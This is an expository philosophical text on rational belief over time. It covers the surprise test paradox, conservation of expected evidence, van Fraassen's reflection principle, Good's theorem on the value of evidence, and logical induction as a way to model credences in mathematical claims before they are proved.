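Sorensen's diagnosis has the odd consequence that the students may lose knowledge without forgetting anything. The teacher's colleagues, with the same information, would not lose it, because they are not the people the teacher wants to surprise. On Monday evening, they could still know that the announcement was true and infer that the test would be on Tuesday.

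Quine avoids this consequence by holding that the students never know that the announcement is true, even on Sunday. On his view, the elimination argument shows only that they do not know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that students normally learn things from a teacher's announcements about her plans, such as which topics she will cover and how she will grade their work. Denying all knowledge of the future would be an excessive response to a puzzle about one test.

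The two diagnoses disagree about whether a rational agent can reopen a possibility it has ruled out. An agent with perfect recall never does this. If such students know there will be a test, it will surprise them only if it is not on the last day they haven't ruled out. The teacher's announcement then works like the sentence about the card. If the students accept the announcement, they rule out Tuesday, which leaves only Monday and makes the announcement false. They therefore cannot know on Sunday that it is true, as Quine concluded.

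Perfect recall is a reasonable assumption about someone who has looked at a coin and will remember it, but it is less reasonable here, as another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A professor says there will be a test on Wednesday or Friday. If the test is on Wednesday, a drug will erase the students' memory of it five minutes after class, and they will falsely remember a class without a test. Suppose there is no test on Wednesday. Right after class, the students know the test will be on Friday. Ten minutes later they no longer know this, even though nobody has taken the drug and their memories are accurate, because they would have the same memories if there had been a test.

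If rational people can lose knowledge in this way, Sorensen's explanation is less strange than it first seems. It also fits how students often start studying when they hear about a surprise test. But it requires students on Monday evening to doubt a teacher they had good reason to trust on Sunday, although all they have learned since is that there was no test on Monday.

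## Predicting one's own future probabilities

The agent with the covered coin can say on Thursday how confident it will be in heads after each possible result, but not which result it will see. An ideal agent in Bayesian epistemology, which models rational belief with probabilities, can do the same for any evidence it might receive.

### The table of possible credences

A Bayesian agent has a credence in each hypothesis, in each possible piece of evidence and in every combination of the two. These determine its conditional credences. Its credence in A given E is

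Cr(A | E) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E).

The agent updates by conditionalization: when it learns E and nothing else, its new credence in A is its old credence in A given E. Its current credences therefore already determine how it would respond to each possible result.

Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.9 in a proposed scientific law and will test the law tomorrow. The law is certain to pass if it is true and has a 1/2 chance of passing if it is false. The agent's credence is therefore 0.9 that the law is true and will pass, 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 that it is false but will pass, and 0.05 that it is false and will fail.

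| Result | Probability of the result | Credence in the law afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.95 | 0.9 / 0.95 ≈ 0.947 | +0.047 |
| Fail | 0.05 | 0 | −0.9 |

These two rows list every credence in the law that the agent might have tomorrow evening. The agent can write both down today without knowing which one it will have.

The table assumes that the agent has thought of every possible result. It also assumes logical omniscience, whereas a real person may not have worked out what their credences imply about each result. A similar rule can apply to credences in mathematical sentences, but it needs a different justification.

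### Why the expected change is zero

The average of the credences in the table, weighted by the probability of each row, equals the agent's present credence. The proof is short. If A is true, it is true either together with E or without E, so

Cr(A) = Cr(A and E) + Cr(A and not-E)

and, by the definition of conditional credence,

Cr(A) = Cr(A | E) × Cr(E) + Cr(A | not-E) × Cr(not-E).

The right-hand side is the weighted average. For the law, it is 0.947 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.9. If there are more than two possible results, the sum has one term for each.

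In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) gives the rule that name and illustrates it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. They treated fear in prison and a lack of fear the same way. For accusers who reasoned like this, every possible observation would have raised their credence in the woman's guilt. No set of probabilities allows that, so if a good life is evidence that someone is a witch, a bad life has to be evidence that she is not.

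For the same reason, nobody should expect an experiment, however they design it, to make them more confident of a theory on average. They can make a favourable result more likely, but that result will then support the theory less strongly.

### Predicting the direction of change

Demski (2019), in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, points out that someone who is fairly sure of a universal law should expect to become slightly surer of it, because they will probably see no counterexample. The slogan that people often make of this rule is therefore wrong in general. In the version in the AI Alignment Forum's entry on the subject, anyone who can anticipate updating in a particular direction "should just go ahead and update now".

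The agent with the test is in this position. It is 95% confident that its credence in the law will go up, yet its expected change is zero, because a probable small rise balances an improbable large fall:

0.95 × 0.047 ≈ 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045.

A reasoner that expects its credence to rise cannot adopt the higher credence today, because that would ignore the chance that it won't rise. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a more extreme example. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will rise to 100%.

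Credences can even move predictably in one direction for a long time. In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Lewis (2023) argues against the common idea that a good forecast should be as likely to rise as to fall at each step. He notes that steady drift is typical when the question is whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose an agent thinks a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting in the next ten days, 1% for each day. After one quiet day, the agent's credence falls to 0.09/0.99, or about 9.1%. After two it is about 8.2%, and after three about 7.2%. At the start, the agent is 90% confident that its credence will fall every day until it reaches zero. The other 10% is the chance of an eruption, which would raise its credence to 1.

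The rule does limit how likely a credence is to rise by a large factor. As Carlsmith notes, an agent should never think there is more than a 1/x chance that its credence will grow to x times its present size. Let c be its present credence and q the chance that it will reach xc. The cases where it reaches xc contribute at least q × x × c to the average future credence. Since that average must equal c, q cannot be more than 1/x. Someone whose credence is 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure that no later evidence will bring them to 10%.

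The same reasoning limits how often a person can expect to change their mind back and forth. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay considers a person whose credence keeps going from 20% to 30% and back. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3. Each fall has a probability of at most 7/8, because it raises the person's credence in the opposite claim from 70% to 80%. The probability of ten rises and ten falls is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, which is less than half a percent. Someone who expects to keep switching between these two credences for months has made a mistake.

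Carlsmith used the rule to find a mistake in his own estimates. In a report on the risks of AI, he had put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the probability of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied only about an 8% chance that such systems would lead to catastrophe if people built them. When he imagined facing these systems, he expected to be much more worried than that, and concluded that 5% was too low. This reasoning depends on trusting the worry he expected to feel.

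### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a general rule of trust in one's future credences, the reflection principle. If Cr₀ is the agent's credence now and Cr₁ its credence at some later time, then

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

If the agent supposes that its later credence in A will be r, its present credence in A under that supposition should also be r. For example, if it is sure that it will be 80% confident of rain, it should be 80% confident already. If it isn't sure what its later credence will be, its present credence should be the average of the possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, as in the table. The principle does not specify how the agent will arrive at its later credence.

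Van Fraassen supported the principle with a betting argument. Consider a bet that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in A regards 0.5 as a fair price for buying or selling this bet. Suppose it is sure that its credence will be 0.8 tomorrow. It sells the bet today for 0.5 and buys it back tomorrow for 0.8. The two trades cancel out, so the agent loses 0.3 whether A is true or false. It could have foreseen this loss, although each trade seemed fair at the time.

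The argument also works when the agent is unsure of its later credence, as Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, shows. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that its credence in A will be 0.8 tomorrow, but its present credence in A on that supposition is only 0.5. A bookmaker can then make a sure profit in three steps:

1. The bookmaker pays 0.5 today for a bet that pays 1 if A is true. They cancel this bet and return the money if the agent's credence tomorrow is not 0.8.
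2. They also make an even bet today. The agent pays the bookmaker 0.15 if its credence tomorrow is not 0.8, and the bookmaker pays the agent 0.15 if it is.
3. If the agent's credence tomorrow is 0.8, the bookmaker sells the first bet back for 0.8.

If the credence is not 0.8, the bookmaker gains 0.15 from the side bet. If it is 0.8, they gain 0.3 by reselling the first bet and lose 0.15 on the side bet, so they again gain 0.15.

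In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) no longer relied on betting arguments, because he thought their model of decision-making might be too simple. He asked readers to imagine a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that the chance of rain is 50%, although every possible set of overnight data would lead to a forecast below 20% by 8 a.m. Listeners who have to decide in the evening whether to carry an umbrella want the best available estimate of the morning forecast, but the evening forecast cannot be that estimate, given the forecaster's own procedures.

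The example supports the weaker principle that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they might later have. This principle also applies to people whose opinions are too vague for exact probabilities. But it does not require the present opinion to equal the expected later opinion. A credence of 0.5 in the law lies between 0 and 0.947, although it is far too low for an agent that expects the test to succeed 95% of the time.

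### When a future self is a bad guide

The reflection principle fails for anyone who expects their beliefs to get worse. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is sure they will take LSQ knows their later credence, so the principle requires them to be 99% confident now that they can fly. But taking LSQ is no evidence that anyone can fly, just as the conjuror's power to make the agent certain of heads was no evidence about the coin.

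Forgetting raises the same problem without any delusion. In an example from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti for dinner expects to forget it later. They will remember only that they eat spaghetti at 10% of their dinners, so their later credence that they ate it tonight will be 0.1. They should still be almost certain of it while eating. A commenter on *Your Future Self's Credences Should Be Unpredictable to You*, a forum post that defends the slogan about updating now, similarly objects that someone who expects to forget a complicated new password next week shouldn't forget it today.

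Misleading testimony causes a subtler problem. Patrick Maher described a magician, Persi, who is so eloquent that he can make a listener certain he knows how a fair coin landed, even if he is guessing. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 90% chance that Persi knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing. If Persi reports heads, the listener will become certain of heads. But the listener's credence should rise only to 0.95, because a guess has a 50% chance of being right. The listener's future certainty is therefore good but not conclusive evidence for heads.

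The possibility of misleading evidence does not by itself give an agent reason to distrust its future probabilities. In the test of the law, the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the law is false but will pass, in which case the result will mislead it. The agent has already allowed for this, so a pass raises its credence to 0.947 rather than 1. Persi's listener, by contrast, will stop allowing for the chance that Persi is guessing.

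Luc Bovens gives a harder example, in which a small-town scientist has apparently strong evidence for an exciting hypothesis but knows that most scientists in this position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, with good reason. The reflection principle implies that the scientist should become less confident now. Briggs defends this conclusion, provided that the scientist expects the later evidence to be sound and expects to respond to it properly. This seems right, because the record of similar discoveries is already evidence about this one, even though the scientist does not yet have the contrary evidence.

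### Restricting the principle to sound learning

Briggs proposes that an agent should follow the reflection principle if it is certain of two things:

- It will update by conditionalization.
- Whatever it takes as evidence will be true.

Briggs also assumes that the agent knows its present credences and will learn exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence. The principle then follows from the rules of probability. Suppose that several bodies of evidence would each leave the agent with a credence of r in A. Since the agent will conditionalize, its present credence in A given each of them is already r. Since its evidence will be true, supposing that its later credence will be r amounts to supposing that one of them is true. Its present credence in A on that supposition is therefore an average of credences that all equal r, so it is also r.

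In the example of the law, supposing that the agent's credence will be 0.947 is the same as supposing that the law will pass the test, and the agent's credence in the law on that supposition is 0.947. So an agent that meets Briggs's conditions is using its present view of how strongly each result would support the law, rather than copying an answer from its future self. A drug or a loss of memory can change the agent's credences without giving it a test result.

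Few people can be certain that they will reason perfectly. For everyone else, Briggs gives a more general formula:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support. For Persi's listener, a later certainty would be too high by 0.05 on average, so the formula gives 0.95. For someone who takes LSQ, Dᵣ is the whole difference between 0.99 and their present credence, so predicting the later credence doesn't change the present one. The formula follows from the probability rules alone, but using it requires a good estimate of one's own future errors. In Carlsmith's example of a flying phobia, passengers who know that they will panic on the plane should not raise their estimate of the risk of a crash beforehand. But Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present one, because his future self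 will have more data.

If it can be reasonable to violate the reflection principle, something must be wrong with the betting argument for it. Briggs argues that some sure losses reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. Someone who believes both p and not-p is incoherent, but someone who only believes that they hold both beliefs need not be, because that belief could be true. Similarly, people who violate the reflection principle may only suspect that they will fail to conditionalize. Briggs thinks the very similar betting argument for conditionalization does reveal incoherence.

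Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch Books* that Briggs's test for incoherence is too strict. Suppose Talbott's diner will later know what their credence is, and now only suspects that they will forget their dinner. This self-knowledge makes the diner incoherent by Briggs's test, though it hardly seems to be a fault. Mahtani concludes that the betting arguments for reflection and for conditionalization either both succeed or both fail. If they fail, the expectation rule still holds for any agent that plans to conditionalize, but the agent needs another reason for that plan.

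### Evidence that does not fit the table

One such reason is accuracy. Among the updating rules an agent can reliably follow, conditionalization gives it the credences it expects to be closest to the truth, provided that its possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. *Updating Without Evidence* (Isaacs and Russell 2022) discusses what happens when an agent cannot reliably tell what its evidence is.

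In one example, someone is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person to arrive is equally likely to be the friend or a similar-looking stranger. The person waiting always recognises the friend, but mistakes the stranger for the friend half the time. Suppose they adopt the seemingly sensible plan of being certain the friend has arrived when they see the friend, and keeping a credence of 1/2 when they see a stranger. Because of their mistakes, they would end up certain three-quarters of the time, and their average credence would be 0.875. They can foresee this bias, since they know the probability that the friend arrives next is only 1/2.

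Isaacs and Russell calculate that the most accurate plan is to have a credence of 2/3 that it is the friend when it is the friend, and to be certain that it is a stranger when it is a stranger. The person will sometimes follow the wrong half of this plan, and will have a credence of 2/3 three-quarters of the time and 0 the rest of the time. The average is 1/2, as the expectation rule requires. Each row of this table is a guess the person might make, not someone who might come in.

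A reasoner who expects to lose track of time can also rationally have a credence now that differs from the one they foresee having later. In a simplified version of a case from Frank Arntzenius, a fair coin toss decides whether a prisoner's lamp will stay on all night or go out at midnight. The prisoner has no clock. At 11.30 p.m. the lamp is on either way, but the prisoner thinks it equally likely to be before or after midnight. The lit lamp rules out only the possibility that it is after midnight and the toss came out against leaving the lamp on. Three equally likely possibilities remain, and the lamp stays on all night in two of them, so the prisoner's credence that it will do so is 2/3. The prisoner can predict this at 6 p.m., when their credence should be 1/2.

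Mahtani, in *Deference, respect and intensionality*, argues that whether people should defer to their future selves can depend on how they pick out the person and the time. In one example, a prisoner at 6 p.m. can think of a later time as "11.30", but can no longer do so when that time comes. The prisoner at 6 p.m. therefore has relevant information that their later self lacks.

In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) considers people whose evidence gets worse although they forget nothing. On Monday, someone begins to build an exact duplicate of their brain in a vat. On Friday they switch it on, and the duplicate has the same experiences and apparent memories as the builder. On some common views about evidence, the builder's evidence no longer supports the hypothesis that they are the ordinary person over the hypothesis that they are the brain in the vat. If people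 should always proportion their beliefs to their current evidence, the builder's credence in being the ordinary person should fall to about 1/2.

Schwarz argues that the builder should stay confident. The builder may have known on Monday exactly what they would learn by Friday, and had seen no reason in it for doubt. The rule "Expected News is No News" therefore applies. Under this rule, people should not revise their beliefs because of information they knew they would receive. Schwarz allows that there may be exceptions, such as people who doubt their own rationality or acquire new concepts.

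A builder who followed the deteriorating evidence could also predictably lose money. In a version where the duplicate has a whole body, the builder pays $0.90 on Monday for a ticket worth $1 if they once went to school. After the duplicate exists, the builder is unsure whether they have a past and sells the ticket back for $0.60, losing $0.30. In another of Schwarz's cases, a person with a lump in their neck has 100 copies of themselves made with harmless lumps, to become confident that their own lump is harmless. They plan to become more confident without learning anything about their lump, which the expectation rule forbids.

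Schwarz argues that nothing forces the builder to give up their earlier beliefs, so the builder has not simply lost information like the forgetful diner, who no longer has the memory. A drawback of Schwarz's policy is that the duplicate, which has the same dispositions as the builder, will be just as confident of being an ordinary person.

### Why the agent should look at the result

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence is worth looking at before making a decision, even when the average of the agent's future credences is the same as its present credence. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson published a forerunner of it in 1931.

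The proof compares two ways of choosing an act. Let EU(a | e) be the expected value of act a if the result is e, and let Σ mean "add up over all results". An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for the whole table, so the best it can expect is

max over a of Σ Cr(e) × EU(a | e).

An agent that waits can choose the best act for the row it turns out to be in, so it can expect

Σ Cr(e) × (max over a of EU(a | e)).

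The expected value of choosing after seeing the result cannot be smaller than that of choosing without looking, because the agent could choose the same act whatever the result. It is larger if there is some chance that the result will lead the agent to a better act than the one it would have chosen without looking.

For example, suppose someone offers the agent a bet that wins 1 if the law is true and loses 5 if it is false. Without the test, the bet has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the agent accepts. If the agent sees the test result first, it can refuse the bet after a failure, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.65. The agent can therefore calculate, before seeing the result, that the test is worth 0.25 to it.

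If the bet loses 50 when the law is false, the agent will refuse it today and still refuse it after a pass. The test is then worth nothing for this decision, although it would change the agent's credence. Evidence is useful to the agent only when it might change what the agent does.

Good's theorem applies to agents that conditionalize on what they learn for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extended it to uncertain evidence, which shifts an agent's credences without making any proposition certain. But the theorem does not apply to agents that will respond badly to evidence. Suppose that after Persi's report, his listener can bet that he has named the right side of the coin, winning 1 if he has and losing 50 if he has not. The listener will accept, because they will be certain that he is right. Before the report, they can calculate that the bet's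 expected value is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.55, so they would do better not to listen.

The act of looking must also not be a clue to whether the available acts will succeed. In a counterexample from Schwarz, a person can look out of a window before choosing between two boxes, and a psychologist has already predicted whether they will look. If she predicted that they would not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. If she predicted that they would, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. The person thinks the two predictions equally likely. If they don't look, they will take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If they look, doing so will convince them that she predicted it, and they will take the black box, which has an expected value of only $0.50 by the probabilities they hold before looking. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by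 what it would bring about, so it implies that the person should not look, even though looking is free.

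## Predicting what one will deduce

On Thursday the agent already has all the information it needs to find out whether N is prime, and only has to finish the calculation. Most models of knowledge and probability cannot represent this kind of learning, which requires no new observation.

In a model made of runs, the agent is logically omniscient, so it could trivially foresee the result because it always knew it.

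Standard probability theory has the same consequence. If A implies B, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of B as of A. Since N could not have been prime, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "N is composite", so the agent must be as sure of the second as of the first. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) make this point about a remote digit of π and note that I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

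One could defend these models by claiming that deduction teaches nothing new, because a valid argument's premises already contain its conclusion. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, replies that mathematicians learned something when they saw the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

In 1962 Hintikka defended epistemic logic as a description of what people cannot defensibly deny. If an agent knows the rules of arithmetic but denies that N is composite, someone could change its mind with an argument it would accept. Jago objects that some arguments are too long for any physical agent to follow. If we require only that a proof exists, even one the agent couldn't follow, the defence merely restates that the conclusion follows from the premises. Whether a proof exists also doesn't change when the agent finds it, so the defence leaves out what the agent learns.

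### Worlds in which N is prime

Hintikka's *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975) changed the model instead. According to Jago, Hintikka allowed an agent to treat a world as possible even if it contains a contradiction the agent hasn't found. On Thursday, the agent can therefore leave open both a world in which N is composite and one in which N is prime. On Friday, its calculation rules out the world in which N is prime.

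This makes N work like the coin. If the calculation gives the true answer in each world, the agent knows on Thursday that it will know whether N is prime, but not which answer it will get.

It is difficult to decide which impossible worlds to allow. If every collection of sentences counts as a world, an agent could know "A and B" without knowing A. Hintikka wanted worlds whose contradictions were too subtle for the agent to notice, and he described them by treating a sentence as a game of drawing objects from an urn. To test "for every x there is a y different from x", one player draws any x, and the other must then draw a different y. The contents of the urn stay the same in an ordinary world but can change in an impossible one, though only after more draws than the agent considers.

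One of Jago's examples is an urn that offers two objects, a and b, on the first two draws but only a on the third. The sentence "For every x there is a y different from x" takes two draws and is true in this urn. "For every x and every y there is a z different from x" needs a third draw, and it is false because when x is a, z would have to be b, which is no longer available. In ordinary logic the second sentence follows from the first. An agent that thinks only two draws ahead can't rule out this urn, so it can know the first sentence without knowing the second.

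However, a calculation can be hard without involving many draws. The equation 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = N involves none. If multiplication works normally in these worlds, the agent knows on Thursday that the equation is true, and "N is composite" follows almost immediately. The words "and", "or" and "not" also work normally, so the agent still knows every logical truth that depends on them alone, however long. Jago concludes that Hintikka's response fails. The general idea of impossible worlds gives the right answer about N, but the urns don't supply the world in which N is prime.

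### Knowledge the agent has not worked out

Another approach keeps logical omniscience but applies it only to what an agent knows implicitly. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, extended Hector Levesque's logic of implicit and explicit belief. In one of their systems, an agent has to be aware of something before it can have explicit beliefs about it. The same idea works for knowledge. If Aφ means that the agent is aware of φ, and Xφ means that it knows φ explicitly, then

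Xφ = Kφ ∧ Aφ.

At each moment, the logician gives the agent a list of the sentences it is aware of. If being aware of a sentence means only understanding it, the list doesn't help with N, because the agent already understands "N is composite" on Thursday. But the list could instead contain the sentences whose truth the agent has worked out. The full version of the paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), also adds time, which could be used to model how an agent acquires knowledge.

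Let c be "N is composite". Suppose Thursday's list includes "on Friday I will know explicitly whether N is prime" but not c, and Friday's list adds c. Then on Thursday the agent knows explicitly that it will settle the question, and on Friday it learns the answer.

This description is right, but only because the logician chose the right lists. A logician could also put ○Xc on Thursday's list and leave out c. The agent would then know explicitly that it will know N is composite, without knowing explicitly that N is composite. Factivity still guarantees that c is true, but the agent hasn't drawn that conclusion.

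We could rule this out by requiring the lists to include the result of every short inference from what is already on them. But a long proof is a chain of short inferences, so the lists would then include every theorem the agent could ever prove, and the agent would be logically omniscient again. The model therefore has to limit how many steps the agent takes each day. A few steps are enough to get from "I will know that N is composite" to "N is composite", but not to finish the calculation.

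These logics also have trouble with vaguer predictions. According to *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2006), the standard versions must name a particular fact to express that an agent knows there are facts it is unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore added a way to say "there is a fact such that".

### Credences before a proof

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Ian Hacking considers someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The standard theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. Hacking instead applies the rules of probability only to logical relations that the person knows about, so the person need not be certain of a theorem until they know it is one.

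On Thursday, the agent can therefore have a credence of 0.9 that N is composite. Like someone waiting for the result of an experiment, it can tabulate its possible future credences. It assigns probability 0.9 to its credence rising to 1 and probability 0.1 to its credence falling to 0, so the average is 0.9.

This is much closer to how mathematicians think. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident of the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's result seemed to be evidence for the conjecture, though it did not prove it.

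Garrabrant and colleagues point out, though, that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof does not determine what credence to have in the meantime. Hacking's agent could equally have a credence of 0.1 or 0.9 that N is composite. To say which predictions about tomorrow's proofs are reasonable, we need a standard for judging credences held before a proof is found.

### Prices for sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed such a standard. They imagine a slow process that adds to a list of proved sentences every day. For example, the list on day n might contain every sentence that can be proved from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, in at most n characters. On day n, a reasoner also gives each sentence φ a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. This is the cost in dollars of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and we can read it as the reasoner's credence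 in φ.

Traders then try to profit from these prices. A trader is a program that specifies each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to produce its instructions for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Ruling out every certain profit would be too strict, because a trader that happens to know one theorem the reasoner hasn't proved could buy that theorem cheaply and wait for a proof.

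Each day, we consider every way of assigning "true" and "false" to sentences that is consistent with the list so far, and we value the trader's cash and shares under each assignment. Consistency here depends only on how words such as "and" and "not" work, so a computer can check it for any finite set of sentences. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

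Suppose a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one daily. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked about 50t cents. After that it gains 50 cents every day, so its profit grows without limit and it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5. Once the theorem is on the list, at least one set of shares must pay out, so the holding is worth at least $10. So prices have to be consistent with the logical relations between sentences as well as with the list of theorems.

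### How to find such prices

The number of shares a trader buys or sells must also vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys one share of φ if it costs less than 80 cents and otherwise sells one breaks this rule, and it trades φ at every price. If its orders had to change gradually, it would do neither at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells.

Garrabrant and colleagues use this fact to construct a logical inductor:

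1. The algorithm lists all efficient traders by going through every pair of a program and a time limit, and stopping any program that exceeds its limit.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget.
3. It combines the copies into one large trading firm. On day n the firm includes the first n traders, and the copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 2^(−k−b).
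4. It looks for prices at which the firm's trades that day cannot gain more than 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true.

Step 4 relies on a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. It applies the theorem to a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the firm would sell, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. This rule is continuous, so the theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these.

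The firm's total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do the same. The firm makes a fixed fraction of that copy's trades and can lose at most $2 on all the other copies, so its gains would also be unlimited. Since its gains never reach $1, no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Confidence in theorems before their proofs

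A logical inductor can often give the right answer a high price long before the proof appears. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems that a program can write down efficiently, even if their proofs are enormously long. Then

P_n(φ_n) ≈ 1,

where ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. If the price of φ_n were below 0.99 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect its profit and start again.

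Suppose, for example, that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs. Running the program on a particular input n proves the sentence "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". The inductor's price for that sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the program takes far more than n days to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

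If no efficient trader could use a pattern, the prices approach the relevant frequency. Assuming that the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" approaches 0.1. The prices of the ten possible digits also come to sum to about 1, even though the inductor has not worked out which digit is correct.

In the coin example, the agent has no evidence favoring heads on Thursday, but the success of similar claims can be strong evidence for a mathematical result before anyone proves it. The agent can then be confident of what it will prove, and it will learn less from the proof than it would have without that evidence.

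### Today's prices and later prices

The inductor is a program, and arithmetic can describe programs. So a sentence such as "the price of φ on day n is above 0.7" also has a price. To state the theorem about an inductor's knowledge of its current prices, let φ_n be a sentence for each day, and let a_n and b_n be a lower and an upper bound. All three must come from efficient procedures. Let δ_n be small margins that shrink to zero, also from an efficient procedure. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

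- If P_n(φ_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") > 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(φ_n) is below a_n − δ_n or above b_n + δ_n, then P_n("a_n < P_n(φ_n) < b_n") < ε_n.

The inductor becomes almost certain whether its current price is within the bounds, except when the price is very close to one of them.

To state the theorems about later prices, we also need expected values. Suppose that X is a quantity between 0 and 1 that some calculation determines. On day n, the inductor's estimate of X is

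E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

For example, if the inductor is certain on day 4 that X is 1/2, the four prices are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/2.

Now let m be a later day, which we get from n by a fixed rule. The rule must be computable in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of m itself. This is a weak requirement, and m could be 2^n, so that on day 30 the later day is more than a billion days away. For quantities X_n that a program can write down efficiently, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

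E_n(X_n) ≈ E_n("E_m(X_n)").

They call this *expected future expectations*. The special case for sentences is *no expected net update*:

P_n(φ_n) ≈ E_n("P_m(φ_n)").

The expression in quotation marks describes the later calculation, so on day n the inductor can estimate the result without running the calculation. The theorem therefore applies to later prices that the inductor cannot yet compute.

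The theorem implies that today's estimate of the later price is close to today's price, but the later price itself may be very different. For example, the price of "the nth digit of π is 7" may be about 0.1 on day n and almost exactly 0 or 1 by day m. The day-n estimate of the day-m price is still about 0.1, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. This is the expectation rule for evidence, applied to an agent that learns by calculating.

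A trading strategy shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose that φ_n costs 30 cents, but the inductor estimates that it will cost 50 cents on day m. A trader can buy one share of φ_n for 30 cents and sell, for 50 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay whatever φ_n costs on day m. On day m, the trader sells its share for exactly what it owes on the bundle and keeps 20 cents. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could repeat this forever. Van Fraassen's betting argument for the reflection principle works in a similar way.

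### A claim about one's own credence

An inductor's prices can also affect whether a sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner that reads your credences very precisely. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is:

"At 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability of less than 80%."

The claim is false if you are 95% confident of it at 10, and true if you are 20% confident. Either way, you could have worked out from your own credence that the credence was badly wrong.

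For an inductor, the corresponding sentence χ_n is true if and only if P_n(χ_n) < 0.8. Suppose that its price were repeatedly 0.7. The sentence would be true each time, so a trader could gain 30 cents a share by buying. If the price were repeatedly 0.9, the sentence would be false, and a trader could gain 90 cents a share by selling. No efficient trader can keep doing either, so the price gets closer and closer to 0.8. The same reasoning works for any fraction p strictly between 0 and 1:

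If χ_n is true exactly when P_n(χ_n) < p, then P_n(χ_n) ≈ p.

The price on a given day is still either below 0.8, which makes the sentence true, or at least 0.8, which makes it false. But it is so close to 0.8 that traders cannot exploit the difference, because their orders must change continuously with the price. The sentence must also look about 80% likely to be true. If an efficient method could pick out days on which it was true 90% of the time, a trader could buy at about 80 cents on those days and gain about 10 cents a share on average.

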